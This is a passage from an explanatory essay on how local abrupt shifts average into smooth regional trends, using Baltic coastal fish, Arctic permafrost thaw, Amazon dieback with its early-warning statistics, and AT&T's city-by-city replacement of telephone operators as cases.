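More years of the same monitoring would have done little to fix the last two faults. Sampling only the inner bays will show healthy perch until the change reaches them, and even then, monitoring that doesn't count stickleback will record the decline in perch but not its probable cause. Eklöf and colleagues had to assemble surveys that covered the outer bays and included stickleback from projects with other purposes. The one long series with a clear break exists because a power station needed a comparison site.

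Herring on the same coast is a similar case. In Stockholm University's *Trawl survey indicates more stickleback and less herring in the archipelago*, the fisheries researcher Henrik Svedäng argues that systematic monitoring of coastal herring over the previous 20 to 30 years would probably have revealed its decline earlier. Herring had long been important to Swedish fishing, so neglect of small or worthless species doesn't fully explain such gaps in monitoring.

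The right size for a monitored unit depends on the species. *Contrasting population genomic structuring of northern pike (Esox lucius L.)* compares pike from Lake Vänern, a large Swedish lake, with pike from the Baltic coast around the Estonian island of Saaremaa. The lake's pike mix enough to count as one stock, while the coastal pike form many distinct local populations. Fishing rules for the coast must therefore either cover an area large enough to include all of these populations or be tailored to individual ones. A coast-wide average could hide the loss of several populations.

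### Recovery so far

Eklöf and colleagues left open whether stickleback dominance is a stable state that would persist if conditions improved. Bimodality, the break at Forsmark and the feedback all suggest that it is. But warming and predation by seals and cormorants increased over the same period as stickleback, so these outside conditions may be keeping perch and pike scarce. To decide between these explanations, someone would have to reverse the outside changes and see whether stickleback still prevented perch and pike from returning.

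They also expected little hysteresis for the coast as a whole because the regional shift was gradual. A gradual shift alone doesn't support this, since the average of isolated patches changes just as gradually and keeps its full hysteresis. Low hysteresis requires fronts that can move back as easily as they advanced, and it is doubtful how far the bays behave that way.

No site in Olin and colleagues' data had permanently returned to predators by 2020. Wiclander Mellgren (2025), in *Pike Numbers are Increasing in the Stockholm Archipelago*, reports on test fishing with rods in 26 bays, half of them closed to fishing. Catches in the inner archipelago were much higher than in 2019 and 2020, including in unprotected bays. In one unprotected bay, they rose from well under 0.5 pike per rod per hour to 4. But Ulf Bergström, one of the researchers behind the earlier studies, said his group had found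 no improvement in the middle and outer archipelago, where stickleback had taken over.

Hysteresis would produce that contrast, since recovery is easiest where the predators never lost control. The contrast would also appear if the inner bays receive fewer stickleback. The increase itself is also uncertain. Joakim Hansen of Stockholm University, who also worked on the 2020 study, warned in the same article that the weather and the timing of the spring could have affected the catches.

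Seals are another possible source of error. *The presence of grey seals affects the chance of catching pike* (Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, 2026) describes a six-year study by the university and the Stockholm county authorities in a protected bay. The researchers marked and recaptured pike, and estimated that the bay held 2,449. When grey seals appeared, the pike stayed but became harder to catch, so rod catches fell sharply. A change in catches between two years may therefore partly reflect a change in the number of seals nearby.

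Official assessments are too coarse to settle the question. SLU's *Fiskbarometern* (2026), an annual report on Swedish fish stocks, assessed eight stocks, including perch and pike, in the Baltic Proper, the sea's main basin, and found none within safe biological limits. An assessment at this scale would not reveal a recovery limited to the inner bays near Stockholm, and SLU says it lacks enough data to assess some of the coastal pike.

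The follow-up work changes the advice for managers. Olin and colleagues recommend keeping the passages between spawning bays intact and concentrating local measures where the bays lie close together, since a gain in one bay can then help its neighbours. They also suggest managing seals and cormorants, whose predation explained more of the variation in the number of young perch and pike than any other local factor. Managing these predators may help pike less than perch. *Sperm performance of coastal northern pike (Esox lucius L.)* cites a tracking study in which 84% of tagged adult pike survived for ten months, which suggests that some pike populations lose most of their fish as eggs or larvae.

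Local measures can do little to limit how many stickleback arrive from the sea. Donadi, Olin and colleagues (2024), in *Reduced predation and competition from herring may have contributed to the increase*, looked for causes offshore. They examined the stomachs of 1,513 herring, a species better known for eating plankton, and found that stickleback made up up to 64% of the diet of those longer than 22 centimetres. In central Baltic surveys from 2001 to 2019, there were fewer stickleback where there were more large herring. These are correlations, but they suggest that heavy fishing for herring could have contributed to the loss of perch in bays many kilometres away.

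Sweden has moved its trawling limit further out to sea in a trial from 1 February 2025 to 30 April 2027, which may affect this shift. As part of the follow-up, Axenrot (2026), in *Hydroakustiska undersökningar i Stockholms och Södermanlands skärgårdar*, surveyed herring, stickleback and other fish near the coast with echo sounding and short trawl hauls. The official monitoring programme of Havs- och vattenmyndigheten, the Swedish marine and water agency, also includes stickleback, which the older coastal programme left out. If stickleback numbers fell, the outer bays could show whether perch return at the same stickleback level at which they disappeared or only at a much lower one. The trial may be too short to show this, because it lasts 27 months and stickleback take two to three years to return to the coast and spawn.

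## Permafrost that thaws abruptly in places and almost linearly in total

Permafrost is ground that stays frozen for at least two years. According to Global Tipping Points' *Permafrost* (2023), it underlies about 14 million square kilometres, or 15% of the land in the Northern Hemisphere. Its top three metres hold roughly 1,035 billion tonnes of carbon (GtC), about 50% more than the atmosphere holds. When the ground thaws, microbes break down the dead plants in it and release carbon dioxide and methane, which warm the climate further.

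*No respite from permafrost-thaw impacts* (Nitzbon, Schneider von Deimling and colleagues, 2024) describes permafrost as more like a large collection of small patches than a single unit. Some patches thaw rapidly and irreversibly, but they do so at different levels of warming, so the total response is *quasilinear*, or roughly proportional to the rise in global temperature. Public debate often assumes instead that permafrost will thaw slowly up to some level of global warming and then collapse across the whole Arctic.

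### How ground ice speeds up local thaw

Much of the thaw is gradual even locally. The top layer of soil, called the *active layer*, thaws every summer and refreezes every winter, and in a warming climate the thaw reaches deeper each year. Alaska Native News' *Global study indicates widespread permafrost degradation* reports that the active layer thickened significantly at 55% of Arctic monitoring sites from 2000 to 2024.

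Abrupt thaw happens only where the ground contains excess ice, which is more ice than the soil's pores can hold. When this ice melts, the ground sinks and forms a landscape of hollows and collapsed slopes called *thermokarst*. Meltwater often collects in the hollows and forms lakes. The lakes are dark, so they absorb a lot of sunlight and pass the heat to the frozen ground below. A layer under each lake then stays unfrozen all year, the banks crumble, and the lake grows and melts more ice.

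On a slope, melting ice at the base of the active layer can make the ground above it collapse, forming a thaw slump. Heatwaves have triggered slumps in Canada, Alaska and Russia. *Permafrost and Freshwater Systems in the Arctic as Tipping Elements* (Brovkin, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) cites a satellite study of 70,000 square kilometres in which more than 4,000 slumps had started since 1984. The slumps covered 64 square kilometres, less than 0.1% of the area. Infobae's *Más de 40 mil cráteres y un suelo que ya expulsa carbono* (2026) reports that the Woodwell Climate Research Center has identified more than 40,000 collapses across the Arctic, some of them 3 metres deep.

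No amount of cooling would undo this damage within a human lifetime. The ground could refreeze, but the surface would stay deformed, and the lost ice and carbon took thousands of years to build up. In Lake Veluwe, by contrast, the plants returned once phosphorus had fallen far enough.

But subsidence doesn't always lead to runaway thaw. In *Drying of tundra landscapes will limit subsidence-induced acceleration of permafrost thaw*, Painter, Coon and colleagues (2023) simulated a well-studied, carbon-rich tundra site. As the ground sank, more water ran off and the landscape dried, which limited how much the thaw accelerated. The environments where researchers expect thermokarst cover only about 20% of the Arctic permafrost region. The total is therefore smooth partly because some ground changes gradually anyway, and only partly because abrupt shifts average out.

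### Why the total stays close to a straight line

Nitzbon and his co-authors adopted a definition of a tipping point with three conditions. Change must become self-perpetuating, it must do so beyond a particular level of warming, and the effects on the Earth system must be substantial and widespread. They then reviewed the literature on each process that might accelerate thaw, and asked over what distance it acts. Nitzbon, Schneider von Deimling and colleagues (2023) had summarised the processes in a conference poster, *Is Arctic Permafrost a Climate Tipping Element?*

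| Process | Effect on permafrost |
|---|---|
| Thaw lakes | Speed up thaw and the loss of ground ice |
| Erosion by flowing water | Removes ground ice quickly, but also drains thaw lakes |
| Year-round unfrozen layers that form after a local disturbance | Make thaw self-sustaining, because they change how heat and water move through the ground |
| Wildfire and changes in vegetation | Affect the long-term stability of permafrost |
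| Shrubs and trees spreading north | Speed up thaw in some ways and slow it in others, through snow cover and reflected sunlight |
| Heat from microbes | Might speed up thaw locally |
| Release of carbon to the atmosphere | Warms the whole planet, but too weakly to sustain itself |

Only the last process connects distant places. A thaw lake in Alaska doesn't affect the ground in Siberia, so the local feedbacks can't make the whole region shift together. Microbial heat is the basis for a proposed "compost bomb", in which decomposing soil warms itself until it releases its carbon abruptly. Global Tipping Points calls this unlikely because it would need a lot of easily decomposed material and little ice, and few areas have both.

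The carbon feedback does couple all the units, so its strength matters. Suppose that 1 °C of warming releases enough carbon to cause a further g °C. That extra warming releases more carbon in turn, and the total becomes

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

as long as g is below 1. The feedback can sustain itself only if g reaches 1. A recent study, which Common Dreams' *'A Wake-Up Call'* describes, estimates that permafrost, wetlands, wildfires and inland waters together could amplify this century's warming by 20–30%. Even 30% corresponds to a g of only 0.23, and permafrost accounts for about half of the emissions involved.

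Projections also fit a straight line fairly well. Global Tipping Points gives a loss of 25% of the near-surface permafrost volume for each additional degree of warming, and a release of 18 GtC per degree (range 3 to 41) from gradual thaw. If the 25% refers to today's volume, four more degrees would remove all of it, bringing total warming from about 1.4 °C now to roughly 5.4 °C. *Thawing permafrost*, an announcement from the Alfred Wegener Institute, the German polar research centre where Nitzbon works, puts total loss at 5 to 6 °C of warming.

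Climate models also provide some evidence of how widely the local thresholds are spread. An analysis of the current generation of global models, cited in *Status of Earth system tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues, 2025), found abrupt drops in frozen soil water in 19 models, at between 1.2 and 3.3 °C of global warming. It found similar drops in a related measure of soil moisture in eight models, at between 1.0 and 3.8 °C. The shifts were individually small but widely distributed, with a combined area of more than a million square kilometres. These temperature ranges overstate the differences between places, though, because the models also differ on when a given place will thaw.

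### A smooth total is not a safe one

Some earlier assessments proposed a global permafrost threshold above 5 °C of warming. Nitzbon told Geographical that such a figure could be misread as "some kind of a safety margin". If the response is linear, there is no such margin, because each increment of warming thaws more land.

By the figures above, each additional tenth of a degree of warming thaws about 2.5% of today's near-surface permafrost and releases 1.8 GtC, equal to about two months of current fossil-fuel emissions. The effect is about the same whether the world warms from 1.5 to 1.6 °C or from 3.0 to 3.1 °C. Cutting emissions therefore remains worthwhile as long as some permafrost is left, because less warming preserves more of it.

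Because total permafrost loss is almost linear with warming, there is no obvious physical point at which to set a limit. Linearity alone doesn't show that any loss is unacceptable, although Nitzbon and colleagues come close to saying it does. Whether the loss per tenth of a degree is tolerable depends on the damage it does.

That damage can be severe even if the total has no tipping point, because a linear increase can still be steep. *A Review of Abrupt Permafrost Thaw* cites an estimate that by 2050 thaw could damage 120,000 buildings, 40,000 kilometres of roads and 9,500 kilometres of pipelines, and affect about 3.6 million people. For a village on ice-rich ground, the local threshold is the one that matters. Permafrost loss in Finnmark, northern Norway, is probably irreversible at today's level of warming, according to the University of Oslo's *Thawing permafrost*.

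The gradual release of carbon from Arctic permafrost could also contribute to abrupt changes elsewhere, because it adds to the warming that drives ice sheets, ocean currents and the Amazon rainforest towards their tipping points. *Permafrost Carbon-Climate Feedback Increases Earth System Tipping Risks* (2026), from the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative, a network of policy experts, summarises a study of this risk.

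### The case for calling permafrost a tipping element

The 2025 Global Tipping Points report, which contains the chapter by Armstrong McKay and colleagues, classes land permafrost as a tipping system at the regional but not the global scale. It assigns medium confidence to both judgements, as the 2023 report did. For the regional judgement, medium confidence means that several independent lines of evidence point to self-sustaining thaw, but its strength or timing is uncertain and observational support is limited or contested.

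Nitzbon co-wrote the chapter and the report relies on his 2024 paper, so it is not an independent check on his argument. It does show that opinion has moved, since Armstrong McKay had himself led a 2022 assessment that counted permafrost among the climate's tipping elements. But another chapter, *Earth System Tipping Points and Risks* (Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues, 2025), still lists permafrost among the systems whose tipping points current warming may already have reached, without specifying a regional scale.

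Brovkin and colleagues defend a broader definition of tipping that covers changes that are nonlinear, irreversible over several decades, or both. Irreversible thaw would then count as tipping even if the total grew linearly. They agree with Nitzbon that local shifts average out into gradual change at the continental scale, so this part of the dispute is mostly about terminology.

The disagreement about time is more substantial. Thawed soil can go on releasing carbon for centuries, and deep ground warms slowly, so at any moment less carbon has been lost than existing warming will eventually release. Brovkin and colleagues suspect that the eventual response to a given temperature is less linear than the response so far, because areas with large carbon stores will lose much more once decomposition catches up. A nearly linear response up to 2100 wouldn't rule this out. They also point to simulations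 in which parts of the Arctic settle into different stable states, depending on how much organic matter the soil contains when the climate stabilises. Some land might then never regain its former carbon, even if temperatures returned to pre-industrial levels, much as hysteresis can persist in the average of many patches.

Their evidence from the past is ambiguous. Ice cores show that atmospheric carbon dioxide jumped three times as the last ice age ended, by 10 to 12 parts per million each time. Each jump required about 50 GtC, and thawing permafrost is a plausible source. But the jumps coincided with abrupt warming, which can tip many separate patches of permafrost at once. The ice cores therefore suggest that permafrost can release carbon quickly when the climate warms quickly, which is worrying, but they don't show that permafrost has a global threshold.

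### Abrupt thaw in carbon estimates and models

Terrain prone to thermokarst covers a fifth of the permafrost area but holds about half of its carbon. Brovkin and colleagues note that global and regional models don't yet include the formation of thermokarst through abrupt thaw, so the abrupt shifts in the 19 models must have other causes. Omitting the processes most likely to make the total nonlinear seriously weakens the model-based evidence that it is linear. The argument about distance is stronger because it depends on how far each feedback can reach, not on a simulation of the whole Arctic.

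Both Global Tipping Points reports use the estimate that abrupt thaw would add about 40% to the emissions from gradual thaw by 2300 if greenhouse gas emissions stay high. It could add proportionally more to warming, because waterlogged ground releases methane. *Permafrost Thaw and Wildfires Continue to Decrease the Remaining Carbon Budget*, an ICCI summary of a January 2026 study, reports that including abrupt thaw and wildfire together shrinks the amount of carbon people can still emit by a further 25% for a limit of 1.5 °C and 17% for 2 °C. By contrast, a study that Armstrong McKay and colleagues cite found that permafrost emissions would reduce this budget by about 11–13% by 2300, under 2 or 3 °C of warming.

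If abrupt thaw always added 40%, the total would rise more steeply with warming but still in a straight line. *Fast response of cold ice-rich permafrost in northeast Siberia*, a regional study, suggests that the addition may grow with warming. In its simulations up to 2100, including thermokarst increased the amount of carbon affected by thaw up to threefold under moderate warming, when stabilising feedbacks slowed the process, and up to twelvefold under strong warming. These are upper estimates for one very icy region, and much of the carbon in the thawed ground would still be there in 2100. But if other ice-rich regions behave the same way, each degree of warming will add more to the total than the last, and "quasilinear" will be a poor description even without a tipping point.

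Simulations of gradual thaw can't show whether abrupt local thaw adds up to a nearly linear total. *Estimating Vulnerable Carbon in Thawing Northern High-Latitude Permafrost Using CMIP6 Climate Projections* (Nadeem, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2026) estimates that thawed ground would contain 115, 180, 260 and 300 GtC of decomposable carbon by 2100 in four scenarios, ordered from lowest to highest emissions. These figures show no jump, but the calculation is based on the deepening of the active layer, so it would not show the effect of new lakes and slumps.

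The Arctic can turn from a carbon sink into a carbon source without crossing a tipping point, although reports of such a change can sound like evidence of one. Its carbon balance is the difference between what plants absorb and what the land releases, so it changes sign when releases slowly overtake absorption. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *How a new permafrost climate model fits a dangerous pattern*, describes a model that adds deep deposits of peat and frozen sediment, and in which the northern land becomes a source in the 2050s. Most current models keep it a sink until 2100. Burke (2026), in *Northern high latitudes could become a net carbon source below 2 °C*, reports that permafrost emissions raise the risk of such a switch by more than 50% at 2 °C in a low-emission scenario, while expanding vegetation counteracts it.

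Satellites can observe the individual units that the large models leave out. The slumps in the 70,000-square-kilometre survey average less than two hectares, or fewer than 20 pixels in the 30-metre images used to map them. The 10-metre resolution of newer satellites makes slumps easier to detect. Brovkin and colleagues say that measuring how much soil the slumps displace, and therefore how much carbon is affected, requires even finer images and data on changes in ground height.

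## The Amazon rainforest and early-warning signals lost in the average

The Amazon rainforest supplies part of its own rain. Trade winds carry moisture in from the Atlantic. After it falls as rain, trees return much of it to the air, and the wind carries it further west. A loss of trees in the eastern Amazon could therefore dry out the forest downwind, whereas distant patches of permafrost barely affect one another. If warming and deforestation weakened this cycle enough, large areas might turn to savanna together. Fire, the other main feedback, acts more locally. Brando, Barlow and Macedo (2025) review the evidence in *Tipping Points of Amazonian Forests* and point out that stress can also change the forest gradually, as it loses resilience, the ability to recover from disturbances.

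### Dieback in single cells of climate models

*Evidence of localised Amazon rainforest dieback in CMIP6 models* (Parry, Ritchie and Cox, 2022) looks for abrupt losses in seven climate models that simulate vegetation. In these runs, carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year from its pre-industrial level, doubling after about 70 years. Deforestation was left out to isolate the effect of climate change.

The units are grid cells, the squares into which a model divides the land. Parry and colleagues counted a cell as dying back abruptly if it met three conditions. Its vegetation had to lose at least 2 kilograms of carbon per square metre within 15 years, and that loss had to make up at least a quarter of the cell's overall change. The yearly loss also had to be at least three times the model's natural variability, which they calculated from a run with constant carbon dioxide.

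Five of the seven models produced such cells. In one of them, TaiESM1, about 20% of northern South America had died back abruptly at about 1.7 °C of global warming, and about 40% by 3 °C. Averaged over all the models, the affected share rises roughly in a straight line between 1.3 and 3 °C, to about 20%. Some of that smoothness comes from averaging models that differ in when the forest dies. Parry and colleagues estimate that each degree of warming beyond 1.5 °C causes abrupt losses in a further 7% of the region, give or take 5 percentage points.

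The region's total vegetation carbon shows almost none of these local shifts. Only one cluster of abrupt shifts is visible in it, at about 1.3 °C in the model GFDL-ESM4. The total hides the others partly because they happen at different times, and partly because it includes cells where extra carbon dioxide makes plants grow faster, which largely offsets the losses. Some models show the region as a whole gaining carbon, while others show it losing carbon.

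The count of five models is generous, because most of the shifts detected in EC-Earth3-Veg are due to natural variability, and their number depends heavily on the detection limit. Another model, UKESM1-0-LL, shows no dieback, although an earlier generation of the model showed large-scale forest loss.

Parry and colleagues also searched the cells that died back for critical slowing down, the slower recovery that many systems show near a threshold, and found no reliable sign of it. A warning can therefore be missing even without averaging. Slowing down appears only if the driver changes more slowly than the system responds, and 70 years is short compared with the life of a rainforest tree.

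A more specific indicator, the temperature difference between the warmest and coolest months, did better. In many cells it grew before the forest died, which is consistent with harsher dry seasons. The forest died back abruptly at some point in the run in about 10% of cells where this difference increased by 0.5 °C per degree of global warming, and in about 60% of cells where it increased by 1 °C per degree.

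### Slower recovery in the satellite record

Boulton, Lenton and Boers (2022), in *Pronounced loss of Amazon rainforest resilience since the early 2000s*, used satellite measurements of *vegetation optical depth*, which is derived from microwaves and depends on how much water the plants contain. They divided the Amazon basin into squares about 25 kilometres wide and kept the 6,369 that were at least 80% evergreen broadleaf forest in 2001 and contained no visible farmland or settlements. For each square, they removed the trend and the seasonal cycle from the monthly values for 1991 to 2016, then calculated the lag-1 autocorrelation in a moving five-year window.

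From 2003, autocorrelation rose in 76.2% of the squares. The rise was strongest in drier areas and weaker in squares more than about 200 kilometres from human land use. Boulton and colleagues calculated autocorrelation for each square and then averaged the results across the forest, rather than averaging the vegetation data first, so they could still map where recovery had slowed. They measured the trend in this average with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a series always rises and −1 if it always falls. The value was 0.59 for the full period and 0.91 from 2003.

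A shared cause such as drought could produce a rise in three-quarters of the forest at once, but so could a change of instruments. Tao, Wigneron and colleagues (2023), in *Little evidence that Amazonian rainforests are approaching a tipping point*, suspect that instruments explain much of the rise. The data combine measurements from several satellites, and the number of sensors grew from two to four in 2002 and 2003, when the rise began. Optical depth also jumped in 2009 and 2012, when sensors changed again and severe floods soaked the ground under the trees. Radar signals that hardly penetrate the canopy showed no such jumps.

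Tao and colleagues repeated the calculation with radar data from 1992 to 2018. Autocorrelation still rose, but τ was only 0.17, and some of the increase had reversed since about 2016. The increases followed the droughts of 1997–98, 2005, 2010 and 2015. The radar record also combines several satellites, so it could have the same problem, although none of its turning points coincides with a change of sensor. Boulton and colleagues had tested whether changes in the number of satellite passes explained their trend by using a single random day per month, and the trend remained. That test controls for the number of observations but not for differences between instruments.

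Other researchers have since questioned the indicator itself. *Reliability of vegetation resilience estimates depends on biomass density* (Smith and Boers, 2023) compared recovery rates estimated from autocorrelation with those estimated from variance, which should match. In optical satellite data, the match was particularly poor for evergreen broadleaf forest, the main vegetation of the Amazon. *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators* (Liu, Morr and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this mismatch to data gaps caused by clouds. It also found that outliers lower the measured autocorrelation, which makes a forest look more resilient than it is. Even a good match is weak evidence that the estimates are reliable, because in a series without gaps the match depends mainly on the size of the first data point.

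*Physiological fidelity of a satellite-derived forest resilience indicator in the Amazon* (2026) provides some support for the indicator. It compares satellite data with field measurements of the *hydraulic safety margin*, a measure of how well trees can cope with drier conditions. Forests with smaller margins had higher autocorrelation, and the margin explained up to 57% of the differences between sites. Adding the local water deficit raised this to as much as 83%. The result depended on the vegetation index, the time between images and the length of the window. The study also compares sites, so it doesn't show that rising autocorrelation at one site means the forest there is nearing a threshold.

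*Estimating the resilience of non-stationary systems* (2026) compares the resilience of the world's vegetation in 2001–2012 and 2013–2025. It finds a slight overall tendency towards lower resilience, but notes that such estimates vary widely with method and data.

Van Passel, Van Meerbeek and colleagues (2026), in *Higher tree diversity reduces the likelihood of Amazon tipping points*, tested how averaging affects an early-warning signal, rising autocorrelation. In monthly images of canopy greenness from 2001 to 2019, autocorrelation rose in 40% of pixels, each covering about 25 square kilometres. When they averaged the greenness over regions of about 210,000 square kilometres before calculating autocorrelation, it rose in only 20% of the regions. They conclude that the Amazon is more likely to tip in some places than as a whole, and suggest that averaging smoothed out local differences.

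Smoothing or chance could produce this result. Van Passel and colleagues counted any upward slope as a rise, so about half of the pixels would have shown one even if nothing had changed. If autocorrelation fell slightly across most of the forest, noise in the pixel data would still make nearly half of the pixels show a rise, while a smaller share of regions would show one because regional data are less noisy. The number of regions was also small.

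### How an average dilutes the signal

The size of the dilution follows from the earlier equation for a single unit near its usual state. Let each of N units follow that equation with its own autocorrelation aᵢ and with independent shocks of the same size σ. The variance of unit i is then σ²/(1 − aᵢ²), and its covariance with its own next value is aᵢ times that. Because the units are independent, their variances and covariances add up in the average, and the factor σ²/N² cancels when one is divided by the other. The lag-1 autocorrelation of the average is therefore

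A = [ Σ aᵢ/(1 − aᵢ²) ] / [ Σ 1/(1 − aᵢ²) ]

This is a weighted mean of the individual autocorrelations, in which slow units count for more because they fluctuate more.

Suppose that 99 of 100 units keep an autocorrelation of 0.5 while the other's rises to 0.95. That unit's variance rises nearly eightfold, so it accounts for 7% of the variance of the average instead of 1%. But the autocorrelation of the average rises only from 0.50 to about 0.53.

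Such a small change is hard to detect. The standard error of an autocorrelation estimated from T observations is roughly √((1 − a²)/T), so the change equals two standard errors only when T is roughly 2,900. With monthly data, that would take about 240 years, even if the old value of 0.50 were known exactly. In the unit's own record, the rise from 0.5 to 0.95 is about four standard errors after five years. Finer data cost more to collect, but the averaged record could not realistically be extended enough to replace them here.

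The picture changes quickly if more units slow down.

| Units at 0.95, out of 100 | Autocorrelation of the average | Observations needed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 2,900 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 180 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 70 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 20 |

The smallest numbers in the last column are rough, because the formula for the standard error assumes a long series.

These figures also assume that shocks hit each unit independently, but a drought can affect much of the Amazon at once. If all 100 units received identical shocks, one slow unit would raise the autocorrelation of the average only to 0.507, because the fluctuations of the other 99 would no longer partly cancel out and would largely mask those of the slow unit.

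### Flat signals and false ones

When thresholds are spread out, the average can fail to give a warning even while many units are slowing down. For example, 100 units might have thresholds at driver values of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. Each unit's autocorrelation is 0.5 until the driver comes within 10 of its threshold, then 0.9 until it shifts, and 0.5 again in its new state. As the driver rises from 0 to 90, another unit comes close to its threshold each time one shifts, so ten units are always at 0.9 and the average stays at 0.54.

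Excluding the jumps themselves, the autocorrelation of the average then stays at 0.62 until the driver reaches 90, by which time 90 units have shifted. It rises only before the first shift and falls at the end, when few units are left to shift. Someone who began monitoring midway would see a constant value and might conclude that the system was stable.

An average can also suggest slowing down that isn't happening. The economist Clive Granger showed this in *Long memory relationships and the aggregation of dynamic models* (1980). Suppose many independent units differ in their persistence *a*, the fraction of a shock that remains after one step. The correlation of their average with its own value k steps earlier is then the mean of aᵏ/(1 − a²) divided by the mean of 1/(1 − a²). In a single unit, this correlation shrinks by the same factor at every step. In the average, it shrinks by a smaller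 proportion each time, because shocks last longest in the slow units and these account for more of the remaining correlation as k grows. If enough units have an *a* close to 1, the correlation declines only as a power of k, which statisticians call *long memory*.

For example, if the values of *a* lie between 0 and 1 with density 2(1 − a), most units recover quickly and only 1% have an *a* above 0.9. The mean of *a* is 0.33, but the average of the units has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.44. After ten steps, the average still has a correlation of 0.07, while a single unit with an *a* of 0.44 would have one of 0.0003. The average therefore appears to recover unusually slowly, although no unit has changed. Series with long memory also drift for long periods, and a statistical test that assumes short memory can mistake this drift for a trend.

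Differences in persistence can make the indicator rise without any loss of resilience. If half the units have an *a* of 0.3 and the other half 0.8, the lag-1 autocorrelation of their average is 0.66. If the shocks to the slower half double in size, the autocorrelation rises to about 0.755, because the slower units now account for more of the variance. The same rise could occur in a forest if drought became more severe mainly in the areas that recover slowest.

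### When averaging helps

Averaging hides little of the early-warning signal when many units approach their thresholds together. If the signal rises from 0.5 to 0.95 in all 100 units, the average rises by the same amount. This could happen in the Amazon if a long drying trend affected most of the forest and its parts had similar thresholds.

Averaging can also remove measurement error if the units fluctuate together. Suppose that all units follow the same fluctuations, with an autocorrelation of 0.8, and that random measurement error is as large as the fluctuations. Each unit's record then has an autocorrelation of only 0.4, because half of its variance is noise that is uncorrelated over time. In the average of 100 units, the errors largely cancel and the autocorrelation rises to 0.79. If the units fluctuate independently, averaging shrinks the fluctuations as much as the errors, so the autocorrelation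 stays at 0.4.

It is often better to calculate each unit's autocorrelation and then average the results, as Boulton and colleagues did, than to average the data first. With five years of monthly data and a true autocorrelation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.11 for both a single unit and the averaged series, since averaging the data doesn't lengthen the record. But the mean of 100 separate estimates has a standard error of 0.011 if the units are independent. It would clearly show a rise of 0.05 in every unit, which would be too small to detect in the averaged series.

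This method still wouldn't reveal a single slow unit, which would raise the mean of the estimates by less than 0.005, but the individual estimates can be mapped. The extra precision also applies to errors that all units share, so a small artefact from a new satellite sensor would show up as clearly as a small loss of resilience. The large number of squares therefore can't settle the dispute over the Amazon data.

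### Correlation between neighbouring cells

Units that influence one another offer another possible signal. Vasilis Dakos and others argued in 2010 that neighbouring units should become more closely correlated as their recovery slows. Two cells that exchange something, such as moisture or seeds, show why:

y₁(n+1) = a · y₁(n) + c · (y₂(n) − y₁(n)) + σ · ε₁(n)

The equation for y₂ is the same with the two cells swapped. The strength of the exchange is c, and the last term is a random shock. Adding the two equations shows that the sum of the cells keeps a fraction *a* of a disturbance from one step to the next. Subtracting them shows that the difference keeps only a fraction *a* − 2c, because the exchange evens it out. As *a* approaches 1, the sum varies more and more widely while the difference stays limited, so the cells increasingly move together. With c = 0.1, their correlation rises from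 0.10 when *a* is 0.5 to 0.64 when *a* is 0.95.

The signal requires exchange between the cells, since without it (c = 0) the correlation stays at zero however slowly they recover. The neighbours must also approach their thresholds together, because if only one slows to an *a* of 0.95, the correlation rises only to 0.27. Shared weather can even reverse the signal. Two cells that exchange nothing but receive identical shocks are perfectly correlated while both have an *a* of 0.5, but if one slows to 0.95, their correlation falls to 0.52. The correlation also rises if the weather in neighbouring cells becomes more alike, although neither cell has lost any resilience.

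The Amazon meets the first condition in an unusual way, because moisture travels mainly in one direction. Blaschke, Nian and colleagues therefore tested the idea on a simple model first, in *Spatial Correlation Increase in Single-Sensor Satellite Data Reveals Loss of Amazon Rainforest Resilience* (2024). The model has ten cells in a row from the Atlantic coast to the south-western Amazon. Each cell receives rain directly from the ocean, with less reaching cells further west, and recycled rain from the vegetation to its east, with more coming from nearer cells. The researchers slowly reduced the moisture from the ocean until the vegetation collapsed, and compared the correlation between cells with variance and autocorrelation as early-warning signals.

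They then applied all three indicators to the real forest. To avoid the problem that Tao and colleagues had raised, they analysed four satellite records separately, each from a single sensor, and excluded areas with human activity. One of these records covers only 111 months, from July 2002 to September 2011. The correlation between neighbouring cells indicated an overall loss of resilience until around 2019. From 2002 to 2011, the loss was greatest in the south-west and the north.

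This contradicts the radar data for the last few years, since Tao and colleagues found a partial recovery after about 2016. For earlier years, it supports the view that resilience declined, without relying on merged sensors. Boulton and Boers worked on both studies, so the support isn't fully independent.

Blaschke and colleagues place most trust in the result for the south-west, which relies heavily on recycled moisture and so should have the strongest coupling. But strong coupling also lets a shortage of rain upwind reach many south-western cells at about the same time. The droughts of 2005 and 2010 both fell between 2002 and 2011, and widespread drought can make neighbouring cells more alike even if they recover as quickly as before. Attributing the rise to slower recovery requires checking whether rainfall in neighbouring cells also became more closely correlated.

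## The replacement of American telephone operators, city by city

Local newspapers announced the shifts in the American telephone network, often with an exact date, whereas satellite data leave room for doubt about whether any one patch of the Amazon has shifted. In the early twentieth century, most callers in the United States first spoke to an operator, usually a young woman, who connected the call by plugging wires into a switchboard. The telephone company AT&T, the country's largest employer by 1920, then replaced most of this work with rotary dials and mechanical switches. It installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919 and converted its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, at midnight on 4 June 1978.

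In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), Feigenbaum and Gross study how this affected the workers. Their companion paper on AT&T, *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (2022), examines why the change took almost 60 years.

The unit in this case is the *exchange*, the local office where the lines of up to about 10,000 subscribers met. Preparing to convert one took two to three years. The company needed the regulator's approval, new switches, new directories and a dial telephone for every subscriber. The *cutover* took a few minutes, usually at midnight on a Saturday, when technicians cut the wires to the switchboard and connected them to the machines. From then on callers dialled local numbers themselves, so the operators' work went partly to the machine and partly to the customer. Some operators stayed to handle long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

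### A national curve without jumps

The Bell system, made up of AT&T and its regional companies, had almost no dial telephones in 1919. The share on dial reached 32% in 1930 and 60% in 1940, an average rise of just under 3 percentage points a year in both decades. The remaining 40% took until 1978, or about 1 point a year. The share leveled off in the late 1930s, after the Depression had cut investment, and again during the Second World War, when the government restricted the use of copper. Both pauses affected the whole network at once. A single exchange's switch to dial is far too small to see in these figures, because the Bell system had nearly 14 million telephones in 1932 and an exchange with 10,000 telephones made up less than 0.1% of them.

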